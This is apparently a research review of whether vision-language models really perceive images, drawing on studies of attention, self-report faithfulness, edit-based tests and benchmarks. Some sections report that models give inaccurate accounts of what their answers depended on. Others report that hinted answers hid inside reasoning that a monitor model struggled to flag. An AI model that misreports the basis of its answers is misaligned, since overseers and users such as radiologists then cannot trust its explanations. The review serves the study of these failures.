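Liu and colleagues interpret this as models perceiving the evidence but failing to use it. To help the models use it, they darkened the image outside the regions that received the most attention. This raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models, on tasks such as reading receipts and documents. The gain shows that attention is a useful guide to where the evidence is, but darkening the background also leaves less for the model to search through. The largest gain was 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B,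 but for technical reasons the researchers had chosen its regions using the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. That result therefore cannot show that LLaVA-NeXT had found the evidence itself.

*Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) found that models that gave more attention to the relevant object also tended to answer more accurately. But this is a comparison between models, and better training could improve both attention and accuracy. Within three smaller models, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.001 between how scattered a model's attention was and whether its answer was right, so the scatter gave almost no indication of which answers to trust. Yet masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, which shows that these models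 needed what was in those patches.

In the PaliGemma models, the important heads gave 50% to 90% of their attention to the image whether the question was about the color of the strawberry "here" or of strawberries "usually". The models answered "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second. The heads extracted different information for each question, and an attention map does not show that difference.

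A vector's position in the image is also a poor guide to what it encodes. The encoder mixes information across positions, so a vector at the edge of the plate may carry information about the strawberry. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested this by patching in *Where To Look?*. They corrupted an image, restored the vector at one position, and measured how much of the original result came back. In CLIP, the correlation between a position's effect and its overlap with the object was only 0.062 over 100 examples, and in six larger models it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

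The overlap measure used by Kumar S and colleagues exaggerates the mismatch between influential patches and the object's location. It divides the area that the patch and the object's box share by the total area they cover, so a small patch inside a large box always scores low. They cite a highly influential position with an overlap of 0.049, but a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size would score 0.05. Other influential positions did not overlap the object at all, so the mismatch is real, though the correlations make it look stronger than it is.

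Low attention to the image does not prove that a model failed to perceive it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked direct attention from the answer's position to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on pairs of questions fell by 9.6 percentage points when the question came before the image, but did not fall when the question came after it. In the second case, the words of the question can attend to the image first, and the answer can get visual information from them.

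### The Prelim Attention Score

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida turned attention into a practical warning signal. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, start from the idea that a model is more likely to invent an object when it relies on the words it has already written. After "a table with plates and", for example, "cups" is a good guess with or without a picture. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention that goes to those earlier words when the model names an object. If the prompt and image take up the first $m$ positions and the object's name is at position $k$, the score is

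$$s = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(h)}(k,j),$$

where $A^{(h)}(k,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. By default, the researchers use the first layer.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the score on object names in long descriptions by three 7-billion-parameter models. When one invented and one real object were paired at random, the invented one scored higher 85.0% of the time on average. The best earlier method, which uses attention to the image, reached 80.3%. In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) relays the laboratory's description of the score as a way to detect whether an output is grounded in the image, with possible uses in medical imaging. The main tests covered only whether everyday objects were present, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave errors about attributes and relations to future work.

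The score's success does not establish reliance on earlier words as the explanation for it. In the first layer, attention to the earlier words identified invented objects 84.8% of the time, but attention to the instruction did so 84.7% of the time, attention to the image 82.1%, and even attention to the marker that opens the input 83.5%. The attention weights must add up to 1, so they tend to move together.

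The first layer is also an odd place to look for the source of an answer, because its attention weights depend on the input vectors before the language model has combined the words with the picture. The weights therefore cannot reflect how later layers used the image. They could reflect the length of the description so far, since the sum covers more words as the description grows. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that models rely less on the image as they write more, so a useful control would be a score based only on the object's position in the text.

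Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a method that comes closer to testing whether the image mattered. They compared how strongly a model favoured an object's name when it was shown the actual picture and when it was shown a range of other pictures. The best version ranked the invented object higher 82.2% of the time, slightly less often than the attention score, and it required many extra runs of the model.

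The way the researchers decided which objects were real is the more serious problem for telling perception from a lucky guess. They checked each object the model named against a list of the objects in the picture. If a model guesses from its own earlier words that there is a bottle on the table, and there is one, the bottle counts as real. If a score flagged this guess, the researchers' method would count the flag as an error.

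## Can the model's own account of what it saw be trusted?

Most users of a vision-language model can't inspect its activations, but they can ask it what it saw. Suppose someone uploads an X-ray of a wrist and the model says a bone is broken. The person asks how it knows, and the model replies, "I can see a fracture in the lower left."

When a model's output attributes the diagnosis to a fracture in the lower left of an X-ray, it contains two claims. The first is that the X-ray shows this fracture, and the second is that the fracture is why the model gave its diagnosis. A radiologist can check the first claim by looking at the X-ray, but looking cannot confirm the second.

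The model generates the explanation the same way as the diagnosis, except that the diagnosis is now part of its input. After writing "a bone is broken", the model is likely to say where the fracture is, even if the diagnosis was a guess. The explanation could still be accurate, because the model can draw on the vectors it computed earlier, and these may carry some information about what led to the diagnosis. But ordinary training mostly rewards explanations that resemble the ones people write, and people explain a diagnosis by pointing to the X-ray. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested wrote convincing explanations of this kind without being given an image.

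### What a correct description measures

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) compared models' descriptions with their answers on 209 visual puzzles, such as finding the odd one out among several photographs. In a single response, each model described the puzzle as if to someone who could not see it, then reasoned about it and answered. GPT-5.2 judged each description against a reference that people had checked.

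The researchers caution that this measures the description and gives no direct access to the model's visual representation. A model may use a detail it never mentions. A reasoning model may also work on the puzzle before it writes the description, so it may not have used the description to reach its answer.

Their results illustrate the caution well. The last column below follows from their other figures:

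| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 12.0% | 52.0% | 43 of 184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% | 18 of 79 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% | 28 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 27 of 30 |

GPT-4o almost never solved a puzzle that it had described wrongly. For the two newest models, a wrong description made almost no difference to whether they solved the puzzle. An overly strict judge could explain only a small part of this. Human annotators disagreed with the judge on about 13 of Opus 5's descriptions. Even if the judge had wrongly failed all 13, and Opus 5 had solved all 13 puzzles, it would still have solved 14 of the other 17 puzzles whose descriptions failed.

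A faulty description is weak evidence that a strong model failed to perceive something. A correct description shows that the model could produce the right content, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on that content.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model's claim about what its answer depends on can be tested if it implies a prediction. For example, the claim that a film's plot summary is enough to settle the genre, and that the poster would add nothing, can be tested by adding the poster and checking whether the answer changes. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) describes an experiment based on this idea. It defines behavioural faithfulness as agreement between a model's account of what its answer depends on and what the model does after an input is removed or restored.

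They tested ten models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. There were four tasks, each with two inputs:

- naming a film's genres from its plot summary and poster
- deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, from its formula and its graph
- finding the maximum flow through a network, from a table of capacities and a drawing
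- answering a question about a driving scene from six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three

In the two mathematical tasks, both inputs contain the same information. In the driving task, an annotation says which camera view supports the answer.

A model given only one input, $A$, had to answer ($\tilde y_A$), predict the answer it would give if it also had the other input, $B$ ($\hat y_{AB}$), and declare its evidence "sufficient" or "insufficient". A separate run then supplied both inputs and asked only for an answer ($y_{AB}$). The model predicted a change if $\hat y_{AB} \neq \tilde y_A$, and its answer actually changed if $y_{AB} \neq \tilde y_A$.

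Suppose that a model receives only the poster for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, one of the films in the dataset, and answers "Adventure, Sci-Fi" (the replies in this example are invented). It labels the poster sufficient and predicts that adding the plot summary won't change its answer. Given both inputs, it answers "Adventure, Mystery, Sci-Fi". The model predicted no change but its answer changed, which Javadov and colleagues call a silent sufficiency failure. The second answer matches the dataset's genres for the film, but the prediction would have failed even if that answer had been wrong.

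The protocol also tests a model's account of an answer it has already given. Suppose the model receives both the poster and the plot summary, gives all three genres, and reports that it would have given the same three from the plot summary alone but only two from the poster alone. This account in effect attributes the whole answer to the plot summary. If the model then answers only "Mystery, Sci-Fi" when given just the plot summary, neither input alone was enough, and the account left out the poster's contribution.

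With ten models, four tasks and a choice of which input to withhold, there were 80 settings. In 78 of them, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The table gives the median over the 20 settings for each task:

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Declared "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% |
| Even or odd function | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
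| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% |

The prompt probably lowered the predictions, because it told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing and described repetition as the expected result. When the researchers removed that sentence for two models, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still less than half those models' actual rate of 68.8%.

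On the mathematical tasks, it was reasonable for the models to predict that their answers would not change, because a drawing of a network contains the information needed to find the maximum flow, just as a table does. But the models read the drawings much worse than the tables, so their answers changed when they got the table back. A model that called the drawing sufficient was correct about the problem but overestimated its own ability to read the drawing.

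### How much of the change came from the missing input?

The two sides of the comparison came from different prompts, since only one of them asked for a self-report. To check whether this mattered, Javadov and colleagues also compared answers with one input and with both under the same answer-only prompt. For the eight open models, the gap between predicted and actual change remained. But they also measured how often answers changed when they added the request for a self-report and left the input alone:

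| Task | Predicted change | Changed when the missing input returned | Changed when only the prompt differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 8.8% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Even or odd function | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving scenes | 0.9% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

On films, rewording the prompt changed the answer about as often as restoring the poster or the plot summary did. This is partly because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. Tolerating one extra genre in a set of three lowered the headline rate for the open models from 72.1% to 62.9%, so near-misses explain only a small part of it, and many of these answers were unstable.

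This makes the 70.1% figure hard to read as a measure of how much the missing evidence mattered. A model that predicted no change may have been right that the poster held nothing decisive, and wrong only about how easily its own answers shift. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the evidence from this tendency to shift. Adding an irrelevant picture instead of the missing input would help separate them. In either case, the models predicted their own behaviour poorly, so a model's claim that "the image would not have changed my answer" is unreliable.

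The models' accounts of answers they had already given were also inaccurate, and on films they understated the poster's role. Across the ten models, these accounts implied that the plot summary alone would not have reproduced the joint answer in 22.6% of cases, but the actual figure was 54.9%. Instability affects this comparison too, but it shows that self-reports do not always exaggerate the role of the image.

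The protocol compares statements with behaviour and does not examine how a model produces them. Most runs also had extended reasoning switched off. The researchers repeated the experiment with it on for only two small Gemma models, because the other models they tried this way often ran out of space before answering. For those two, the gap between predicted and actual change barely moved. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 might do better with extended reasoning, but nobody has run this protocol on them with it switched on.

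### When a model says that it lacks evidence

Models rarely declared their evidence insufficient, but they were often right when they did. On films, restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of the cases with such a declaration, though answers on that task changed most of the time anyway. For the open models, the declarations beat a random choice of cases by a median of only 6.4 points.

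The driving task gives better evidence. In the median setting, only 28.7% of answers changed, but 100% of the answers that models had declared insufficiently supported did. That setting had only about nine such declarations across 55 questions, and in the worst setting just 28.1% of the declared answers changed. Still, the declarations in this task were clearly informative.

More worryingly, the models often gave no warning when their answers changed. In the median setting, 58.6% of changed answers came with a warning on the driving task and 13.9% on films. Extended reasoning helped in one case. When the smaller Gemma model had only a film's poster, it declared its evidence insufficient 56.7% of the time with reasoning and 5.9% without, and these declarations were about equally accurate either way.

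Models were also good at identifying where the evidence was. When a model credited only one of the two sets of cameras, that set contained the annotated view in 97.3% of cases. The figure was 86.9% when the researchers instead inferred the decisive set by checking which one reproduced the joint answer. But a model can correctly report that the front camera shows the lorry blocking the lane even if the wording of the options determined its answer. These models seem much better at locating the relevant evidence than at reporting what determined their answers.

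### An explanation can use the image more than the answer did

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) measured how much the image and the text each contributed to a model's words. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the inputs that produced it. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

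Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.1 with neither the question nor the image, 0.7 with only the question, 0.3 with only the image, and 0.9 with both. The image adds 0.2 whether it comes first or second, so its value is 0.2. The question adds 0.6 either way. The image's share is then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.6} = 25\%.$$

Parcalabescu and Frank did this with individual words and patches, averaged the results over all tokens in a reply, and summed the sizes of the contributions separately for text and image. In the four 7-billion-parameter models they tested, text contributed more than the image on every task. This is not very surprising, because the text includes the instructions, which specify the task.

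Their comparison of answers and explanations is more useful here. The image contributed significantly more to the explanations than to the answers. The difference was larger when the models reasoned in writing before answering than when they explained their answers afterwards.

A model can therefore answer "a bone is broken" mostly from the question and then use the X-ray to write its explanation. The explanation may mention a real shadow in the right place, which the model may have perceived while writing, even if the shadow did not influence the diagnosis. Correct visual detail is evidence that the model used the image for the explanation. These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the balance may be different in current ones.

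### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more likely than a later explanation to be part of how the model reached its answer, because the model generates the answer from it. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, found that reasoning can change whether the answer is right. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, geometry problems contained entirely in an image. After reasoning, the model correctly answered 162 of the 328 problems that it would have got wrong by answering immediately, but it failed 16 of the 108 that it would have got right.

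In other cases, the answer came before the reasoning. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at each step and checked which option the model favoured. For at least half of the questions that the ordinary version of the same model answered correctly, the model favoured its final answer before writing any reasoning and at every step afterwards. The reasoning in those cases may still describe the image accurately, but the model did not need it to reach the answer.

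Researchers added misleading hints to geometry problems to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what its answer was based on. In one hint, a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, and in another, the model itself had bribed a staff member for the solution. Each model was tested only on problems it usually got right without a hint. The hint was the only text that bore on the answer, so a model that switched to the hinted option had followed the text over the image. Most types of hint consistently shifted the answers of all four models.

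A separate model then evaluated the reasoning in two tests. In one, it was told that there might have been a hint and looked for signs that the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about hints and judged whether the answer was based on the image or on text.

The models without special training in reasoning mentioned the hints less, but their short reasoning often showed the hints' influence. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The models trained to reason mentioned the hints more openly. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly worked out a length of $2\sqrt{3}$, checked it, and then answered 6 because the professor had said so. Yet a reader who did not know to look for a hint found text-driven answers harder to identify in the longer reasoning, which often included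 the hint in a seemingly sound analysis of the diagram.

Memory would probably be even harder to detect this way, because an association stored in the weights, unlike a hint, is not a sentence in the prompt that the reasoning can refer to.

### Writing "let me look again"

Models' written reasoning often includes remarks such as "let me double-check the image". *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided models' reasoning into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark passages expressing doubt about the interpretation of the picture or about the logic. Doubts about the picture became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on, while doubts about logic peaked around the middle.

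They then hid the crucial part of each picture behind a mosaic. The models expressed more doubt of both kinds, so the missing information affected what they wrote. But the models had only a limited ability to decline to answer. A model can write that it cannot make out a number and then use one anyway.

When most models write "let me look again," they receive no new visual information. They still have the same image vectors, although they may draw on them differently. Some systems can also enlarge part of the image. When OpenAI's o3 received a picture with the key part hidden, it enlarged the hidden region, found no usable detail, and declined to answer. Someone could find that enlargement in the system's records, which makes it better evidence of a second look than the model's claim to have taken one. However, this is a single example, and it does not show that the result of the enlargement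 affected the answer.

Asking a model to reason more also does not replace perception. Jin and colleagues found that having models write out their reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.1 points on mathematical problems but lowered it by 4.8 points on counting objects.

### What a self-report can be used for

Self-reports still have some value. Mayne and colleagues (2026), cited by Javadov and colleagues, found that a language model's explanations help an observer predict how it will respond to related inputs. An explanation can be an incomplete account of a process and still carry information about it, much as the declarations of insufficient evidence did on the driving task.

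A model's self-report is especially informative when it suggests that the model did not rely on the image. Jin and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1 was asked whether two tiles in a picture were the same colour. It wrote that one looked much darker, identified the picture as the famous checker shadow illusion, and answered that the colours were the same. The answer was correct, but the reasoning strongly suggests that it came from memory, so a test of whether GPT-4.1 can compare the tiles would need to change one of them.

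The explanation of the wrist X-ray is useful in a similar way. "I can see a fracture in the lower left" gives a radiologist a place to check and a tester a region to edit. If the tester replaces that region with healthy bone and the model still reports a fracture there, the explanation was wrong about what the answer depended on. A warning that the image is too unclear to support a diagnosis is a good reason to get a better image, but a diagnosis shouldn't be trusted just because it comes without one. The models Javadov and colleagues tested usually reported that their evidence was sufficient even when more evidence would have changed their answer.

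## What evidence would show that the model perceived this image?

Suppose a model looking at a photograph of a kitchen table correctly reports a yellow banana and a card with the number 730582. The number is far better evidence that the model used the photograph, because the model could hardly have guessed it, whereas it could have guessed the banana's color from knowing that bananas are usually yellow.

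### How much a correct detail is worth

Probability theory can put a figure on the difference. Let $D$ stand for the model giving a certain detail correctly, $U$ for the hypothesis that the image determined that detail, and $N$ for the hypothesis that it did not. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(U \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid U)}{P(D \mid N)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the correct detail if the image determined it, divided by its probability otherwise.

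If a model would answer "yellow" 90% of the time from its prior alone, the likelihood ratio for that answer is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if the model perceives colours perfectly. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model perceived the image should raise that to about 53%.

A blind guess at a random six-digit number is right once in a million tries. If a model that reads the card gets the number right 95% of the time, a correct answer is 950,000 times more likely from reading than from guessing. After seeing a correct answer, someone who had put the odds at a thousand to one against perception should put them at 950 to one in favour. This applies only to the number, since the same model may have taken "yellow" from its prior in the same sentence.

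The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that a model that did not read the card could only have guessed. $P(D \mid N)$ is an average over every way of answering without reading the card, weighted by how likely each way is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the photograph was in the training data and that the model memorised the number. Then $P(D \mid N)$ is about 0.01, and the ratio falls from 950,000 to 95. Using a new photograph would help, but using a longer number would not, because the model could have memorised that too.

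Correct typical details are weak evidence of perception, even when there are several. If a model relying on its prior would get each of ten details right 90% of the time, getting all ten right is at most $1/0.9^{10}$, or 2.9, times likelier with perception, and less if the details tend to occur together, as things on kitchen tables do. Mistakes can be more informative. If a model that perceives colours is wrong about 1% of bananas and a model that relies on its prior is wrong about 10%, a wrong colour is ten times likelier without perception, which makes it stronger evidence against perception than ten right colours are for it.

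Ahmed and colleagues use a closely related quantity in the theory behind TIDE. This "evidence advantage" compares how probable the model makes an answer $a$ with the image $v$ and without it:

$$\text{advantage} = \log_2 \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q, v)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing)}.$$

If the photograph raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.90 to 0.99, its advantage is 0.14 bits. If it raises the probability of the right number from one in a million to 0.95, its advantage is 19.9 bits. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute this advantage. However, a large advantage does not show that the model perceived the detail in question, because a model that recognises a painting and recites the rest from memory also does much better with the painting than without it.

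### A sequence of tests

A tester who controls the pictures can learn much more than they could from one description. The table lists seven tests, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Test | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New, unpublished image with arbitrary content | The model remembered this picture or its caption | Clues in the question, general knowledge, luck |
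| Same question, no image | The text was enough, if the answer disappears | Recitation, or an answer that any picture would trigger |
| Different image of the same kind | Any such picture would trigger the answer, if the answer changes to fit | The model perceived the subject but not the detail |
| Edit that should change one detail | Recitation of that detail, if the answer follows the edit | Traces of editing, random variation |
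| Edit that should change nothing | Traces of editing and random variation, if the answer stays the same | Why an answer failed to follow a real change |
| Graded edits with matched controls | Either poor eyesight or interference from a familiar pattern | Which source produced the original answer |
| Intervention on activations | The model encoded the detail but did not use it | Backup routes, other pictures |

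A correct description of a new photograph is weak evidence of perception if the subject is familiar. A model can describe a photograph of the Eiffel Tower taken yesterday from what it learned about the tower in training. It is better to choose the content at random, for example by rolling dice to decide the number written on a card, the colour of the ink and the positions of objects in the scene. The tester then knows the chance of a lucky guess.

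Familiar pictures do not always give models an advantage. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open models on pictures from two parts of COCO, a public image collection. The models had probably trained on one of these parts. Accuracy on clear pictures differed between the two parts by at most one percentage point, but the margins of error were around six points, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of memory.

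A "no image" test can leave the picture out or replace it with a blank one, and the two can give opposite results. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models chose driving actions from pictures of roads. When the experimenters replaced the road picture with a grey rectangle, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as it had with the road picture 90% of the time. When they left the picture out, it did so only 10% of the time. Having a picture in the input affected this model's choices far more than what the picture showed.

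MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its decision every time the experimenters blanked the picture and always made the same decision when shown the same picture again, so it got a perfect score on the study's index of image dependence. But when they substituted a picture of a different scene, it kept its original decision 98.6% of the time. Some of that agreement may have been appropriate, because many roads require the same action. Still, someone who had tested the model only with blank pictures would have concluded that it was paying close attention to the road.

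Replacement pictures need checking too, because the original answer may happen to fit them. When Ahmed and colleagues checked the 3,000 same-domain replacements in their training data, they found only two that plausibly showed what the question asked about. Responses to same-domain pictures are still hard for people to judge. Two annotators looking for mirages disagreed on 46 of 140 such responses, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank pictures.

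A tester should ask about the same picture several times before attributing a changed answer to a changed picture. Kimi K3 changed its driving decision for 79.2% of pictures when it was shown the identical picture again, and it changed its decision at the same rate when it was shown a different scene. Its changed answers therefore gave no evidence that it had responded to the new scene.

An edit meant to change one detail must leave everything else the same. *VisualFLIP* (2026), which tests whether answers depend on the evidence that a task requires, tells its image-editing program to make the smallest change that achieves the goal and leave no visible seams. Sometimes a very simple edit, such as mirroring the image, is enough. In the driving experiment, mirroring a road should have changed a decision to turn left into a decision to turn right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made 50 decisions that involved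 a direction, and mirroring reversed none of them. The model changed about 60% of its decisions when the picture was blank, so it was using something in the picture, but apparently not which side things were on.

Image-editing programs leave traces even where they change nothing visible, and a model might respond to those traces. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested this with 500 pictures and statements about them. An editing program either removed an object or was instructed to leave the picture unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, removing an object shifted Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities by an average of 0.061 more than the edit meant to change nothing. This difference is small but clearly above zero, and it was almost the same when the model reasoned in writing first. Editing traces alone therefore cannot explain the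 shifts.

If an answer does not reflect an edit to the image, the change may have been too small to see, or a familiar pattern may have outweighed it. Graded edits with matched controls, as in VI-Probe, help distinguish these causes. So does an enlarged view. *Seeing What Is Actually There* gives models the full picture plus a zoomed panel of the relevant region, with the question unchanged. If the answer becomes correct, size was probably part of the problem. The researchers left out arrows and maps of the edited pixels because these could reveal that something had changed and where.

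With open weights, a tester can also patch activations, which can show that information from the image reaches the answer. A negative result is harder to interpret. *Prior Directions* (2026) found that changing activations consistently weakened answers that followed the prior, but whether this restored the correct visual answer varied by model.

### One description, detail by detail

In a worked example with invented results, a tester who has just eaten breakfast arranges objects on the kitchen table according to dice rolls and photographs them. The photograph has never been online. Asked only to describe it, a model gives a reply that is correct in every detail: "A banana and a mug stand on a wooden table. The banana is yellow. A toy giraffe is upside down in the mug. Seven buttons lie next to a card with the number 730582. Someone has just had breakfast."

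For each detail, the tester then collects 100 similar photographs in which that detail is false, such as tables without bananas or with a different number of buttons. If the banana in the original photograph had no effect on the answer, the model should mention bananas about as often for tables without one, so the rate of false mentions estimates $P(D \mid N)$. Finally, the tester edits each detail in the original photograph.

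| Detail | False mentions in 100 | Edit | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden table | 62 | Steel table | "Wooden" |
| Banana | 1 | Pear | "Pear" |
| Yellow | 20 | Green banana | "Green" |
| Giraffe upside down | 0 | Giraffe upright | "Upright" |
| Seven buttons | 31 | One button removed | "Seven" |
| 730582 | 0 | Last digit changed to 9 | "730589" |
| Someone has just had breakfast | 41 | None possible | – |

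The evidence for the number is the strongest, because the dice made a lucky guess almost impossible and the answer changed to match when a single digit was changed. The banana and the giraffe also pass. The giraffe's position is especially good evidence because toy giraffes are rarely upside down in mugs. With zero false mentions in 100 photographs, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. For a model that describes the giraffe reliably, this gives a likelihood ratio of at least 33.

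"Wooden" has a ratio of at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, and the answer did not change to match the edit. The material in the photograph either had no effect or had too little effect to overcome the prior. "Yellow" did change to match its edit, so the colour can affect the answer, though the prior alone might have been enough to produce "yellow" for the original banana.

The buttons need another test because the model mentioned them but still said "seven" when there were six. If it says "six" when shown an enlarged view, it can count the buttons when they are large enough. If it still says "seven", the tester could try coins or plain dots to see whether the model can count that many objects at all.

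The claim about breakfast is a hallucination, even though it happens to be true, because the photograph does not show what the claim describes.

The tester also runs the photograph through the editing program with an instruction to change nothing. If the model still gives the same number and describes the giraffe as upside down, the earlier changes in its answers came from what the edits changed. If the remark about breakfast appears in some runs but not others, that is further evidence that nothing in the photograph determined it.

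### Current models do use images

Some of the clearest positive evidence comes from testing a model with and without the image. The six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* got 40% to 69% of the basic questions right with the images but only 5% to 9% without them, so the text can account for only a small part of their correct answers.

Removing part of an image is a much weaker test. *Seeing without Looking* reports that when researchers randomly deleted three quarters of the image's vectors, two small open models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models may still have relied on the image, because the remaining quarter may be enough to recognise a bus, especially since the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring patches into each vector.

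Newer tests use fresh material. Google DeepMind released one of the most useful in November 2026, with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) wrote new starting questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question in the final test belongs to a family of four.

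The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly all four times, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of the families. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would have passed only about 61% ($0.97^{16}$). So the errors cluster on certain questions rather than occurring at random.

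*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports single-try scores across all 544 questions, only 316 of which have images. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8%, or about 12 errors per 544 answers. Even if all of those errors were on questions with images, Astra would still have answered 96% of those questions correctly.

The model is unlikely to have got its correct answers from the text alone. The questions were new, and 432 of the 544 remain private, so memorisation should play little part. Some answers are also very hard to guess. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a five-word neon sign. Even if a guesser knew the number of words and chose from six common colours, they would be right about once in 7,776 tries.

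Repeating a question rules out luck but not a stable prior, since a model that always calls bananas yellow will do so four times in a row. The variations within a family are more useful because they change the wording, objects or layout, and a fixed guess fails when the right answer changes. Kelly and colleagues also required that a starting question test a single skill, that at least one model had got it wrong, and that it be simple, relatable and surprising to fail. They did not require that it be unanswerable without the image. Asking the 316 image questions without their images would show how often a model can answer correctly from the text alone.

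The errors are still evidence about perception. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, with 31% involving position, direction or path and 23% involving counting. Additional reasoning reduced visual mistakes much less than it reduced errors on text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy pictures in general, and a score of 96% on such questions is impressive.

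*HumanSightBench* (2026) selected questions that people could solve, regardless of how models did on them. Its 2,876 newly collected items cover seven kinds of task, including reading text, counting and tracking. The researchers removed ambiguous questions and checked the visual evidence for each answer. The models they tested had consistent weaknesses on these tasks, so the high scores on Humanity's First Exam do not mean that perception of simple pictures is solved.

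*StateSight* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about pictures. The largest group of errors came from misperceiving the picture or reconstructing it wrongly, followed by faulty reasoning. Only a few errors involved invented visual facts. A model that misreads a picture may still be using it, so a misreading is not evidence that the model relied on its prior.

Programs can also generate the pictures, so each one is new and its correct answer is known in advance. *SPHINX* (2025) does this for visual puzzles about symmetry, patterns and fitting tiles together. But these puzzles require more than perception, so a model that fails one may still have perceived the whole image. On one of them, which asks for the odd one out among several kinds of repeating border, people were right only 48.4% of the time. Their scores also depended strongly on their experience with puzzles.

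Current models do noticeably worse on scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks, three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the tasks (64%) correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to GPT's 59%.

Artificial Analysis also looked at models with no built-in vision, which can access an image only through tools. If such a model runs a program that measures the pixels and bases its answer on the result, the system as a whole perceived what it measured, by the functional definition used here. This is unusually easy to verify, because the program and its output are in the record and a tester can change the pixels and rerun the program.

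### Checks before the answer goes out

Researchers have developed checks for everyday use that run automatically before a reply reaches the user, since a person who uploads an X-ray will not make 100 edited copies of it.

An obvious test is to ask the model the same question without the image and compare the answers. This roughly doubles the number of model runs. If the answers differ, the image probably mattered, as long as the model's answers don't vary that much when the same input is repeated. If they agree, the image may still have mattered, so a system that withheld every such answer would lose many that were correct and based on the image.

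*The Illusion of Grounding* tested a related check for models that receive a picture and a written document. The check compares the model's answer with the answer it gives from the picture alone. The paper tested three responses to a disagreement between these answers, including in a difficult case where the document was correct and the picture was badly blurred. Without the check, the four models were right 95% to 97% of the time. Using the picture-only answer lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 percentage points, and choosing the more confident answer lowered it by 3 to 9 points. Declining to answer kept accuracy at 92% to 97%, but the models then answered only about half of the questions. The check can detect that the two sources disagree, but it can't determine which one is right.

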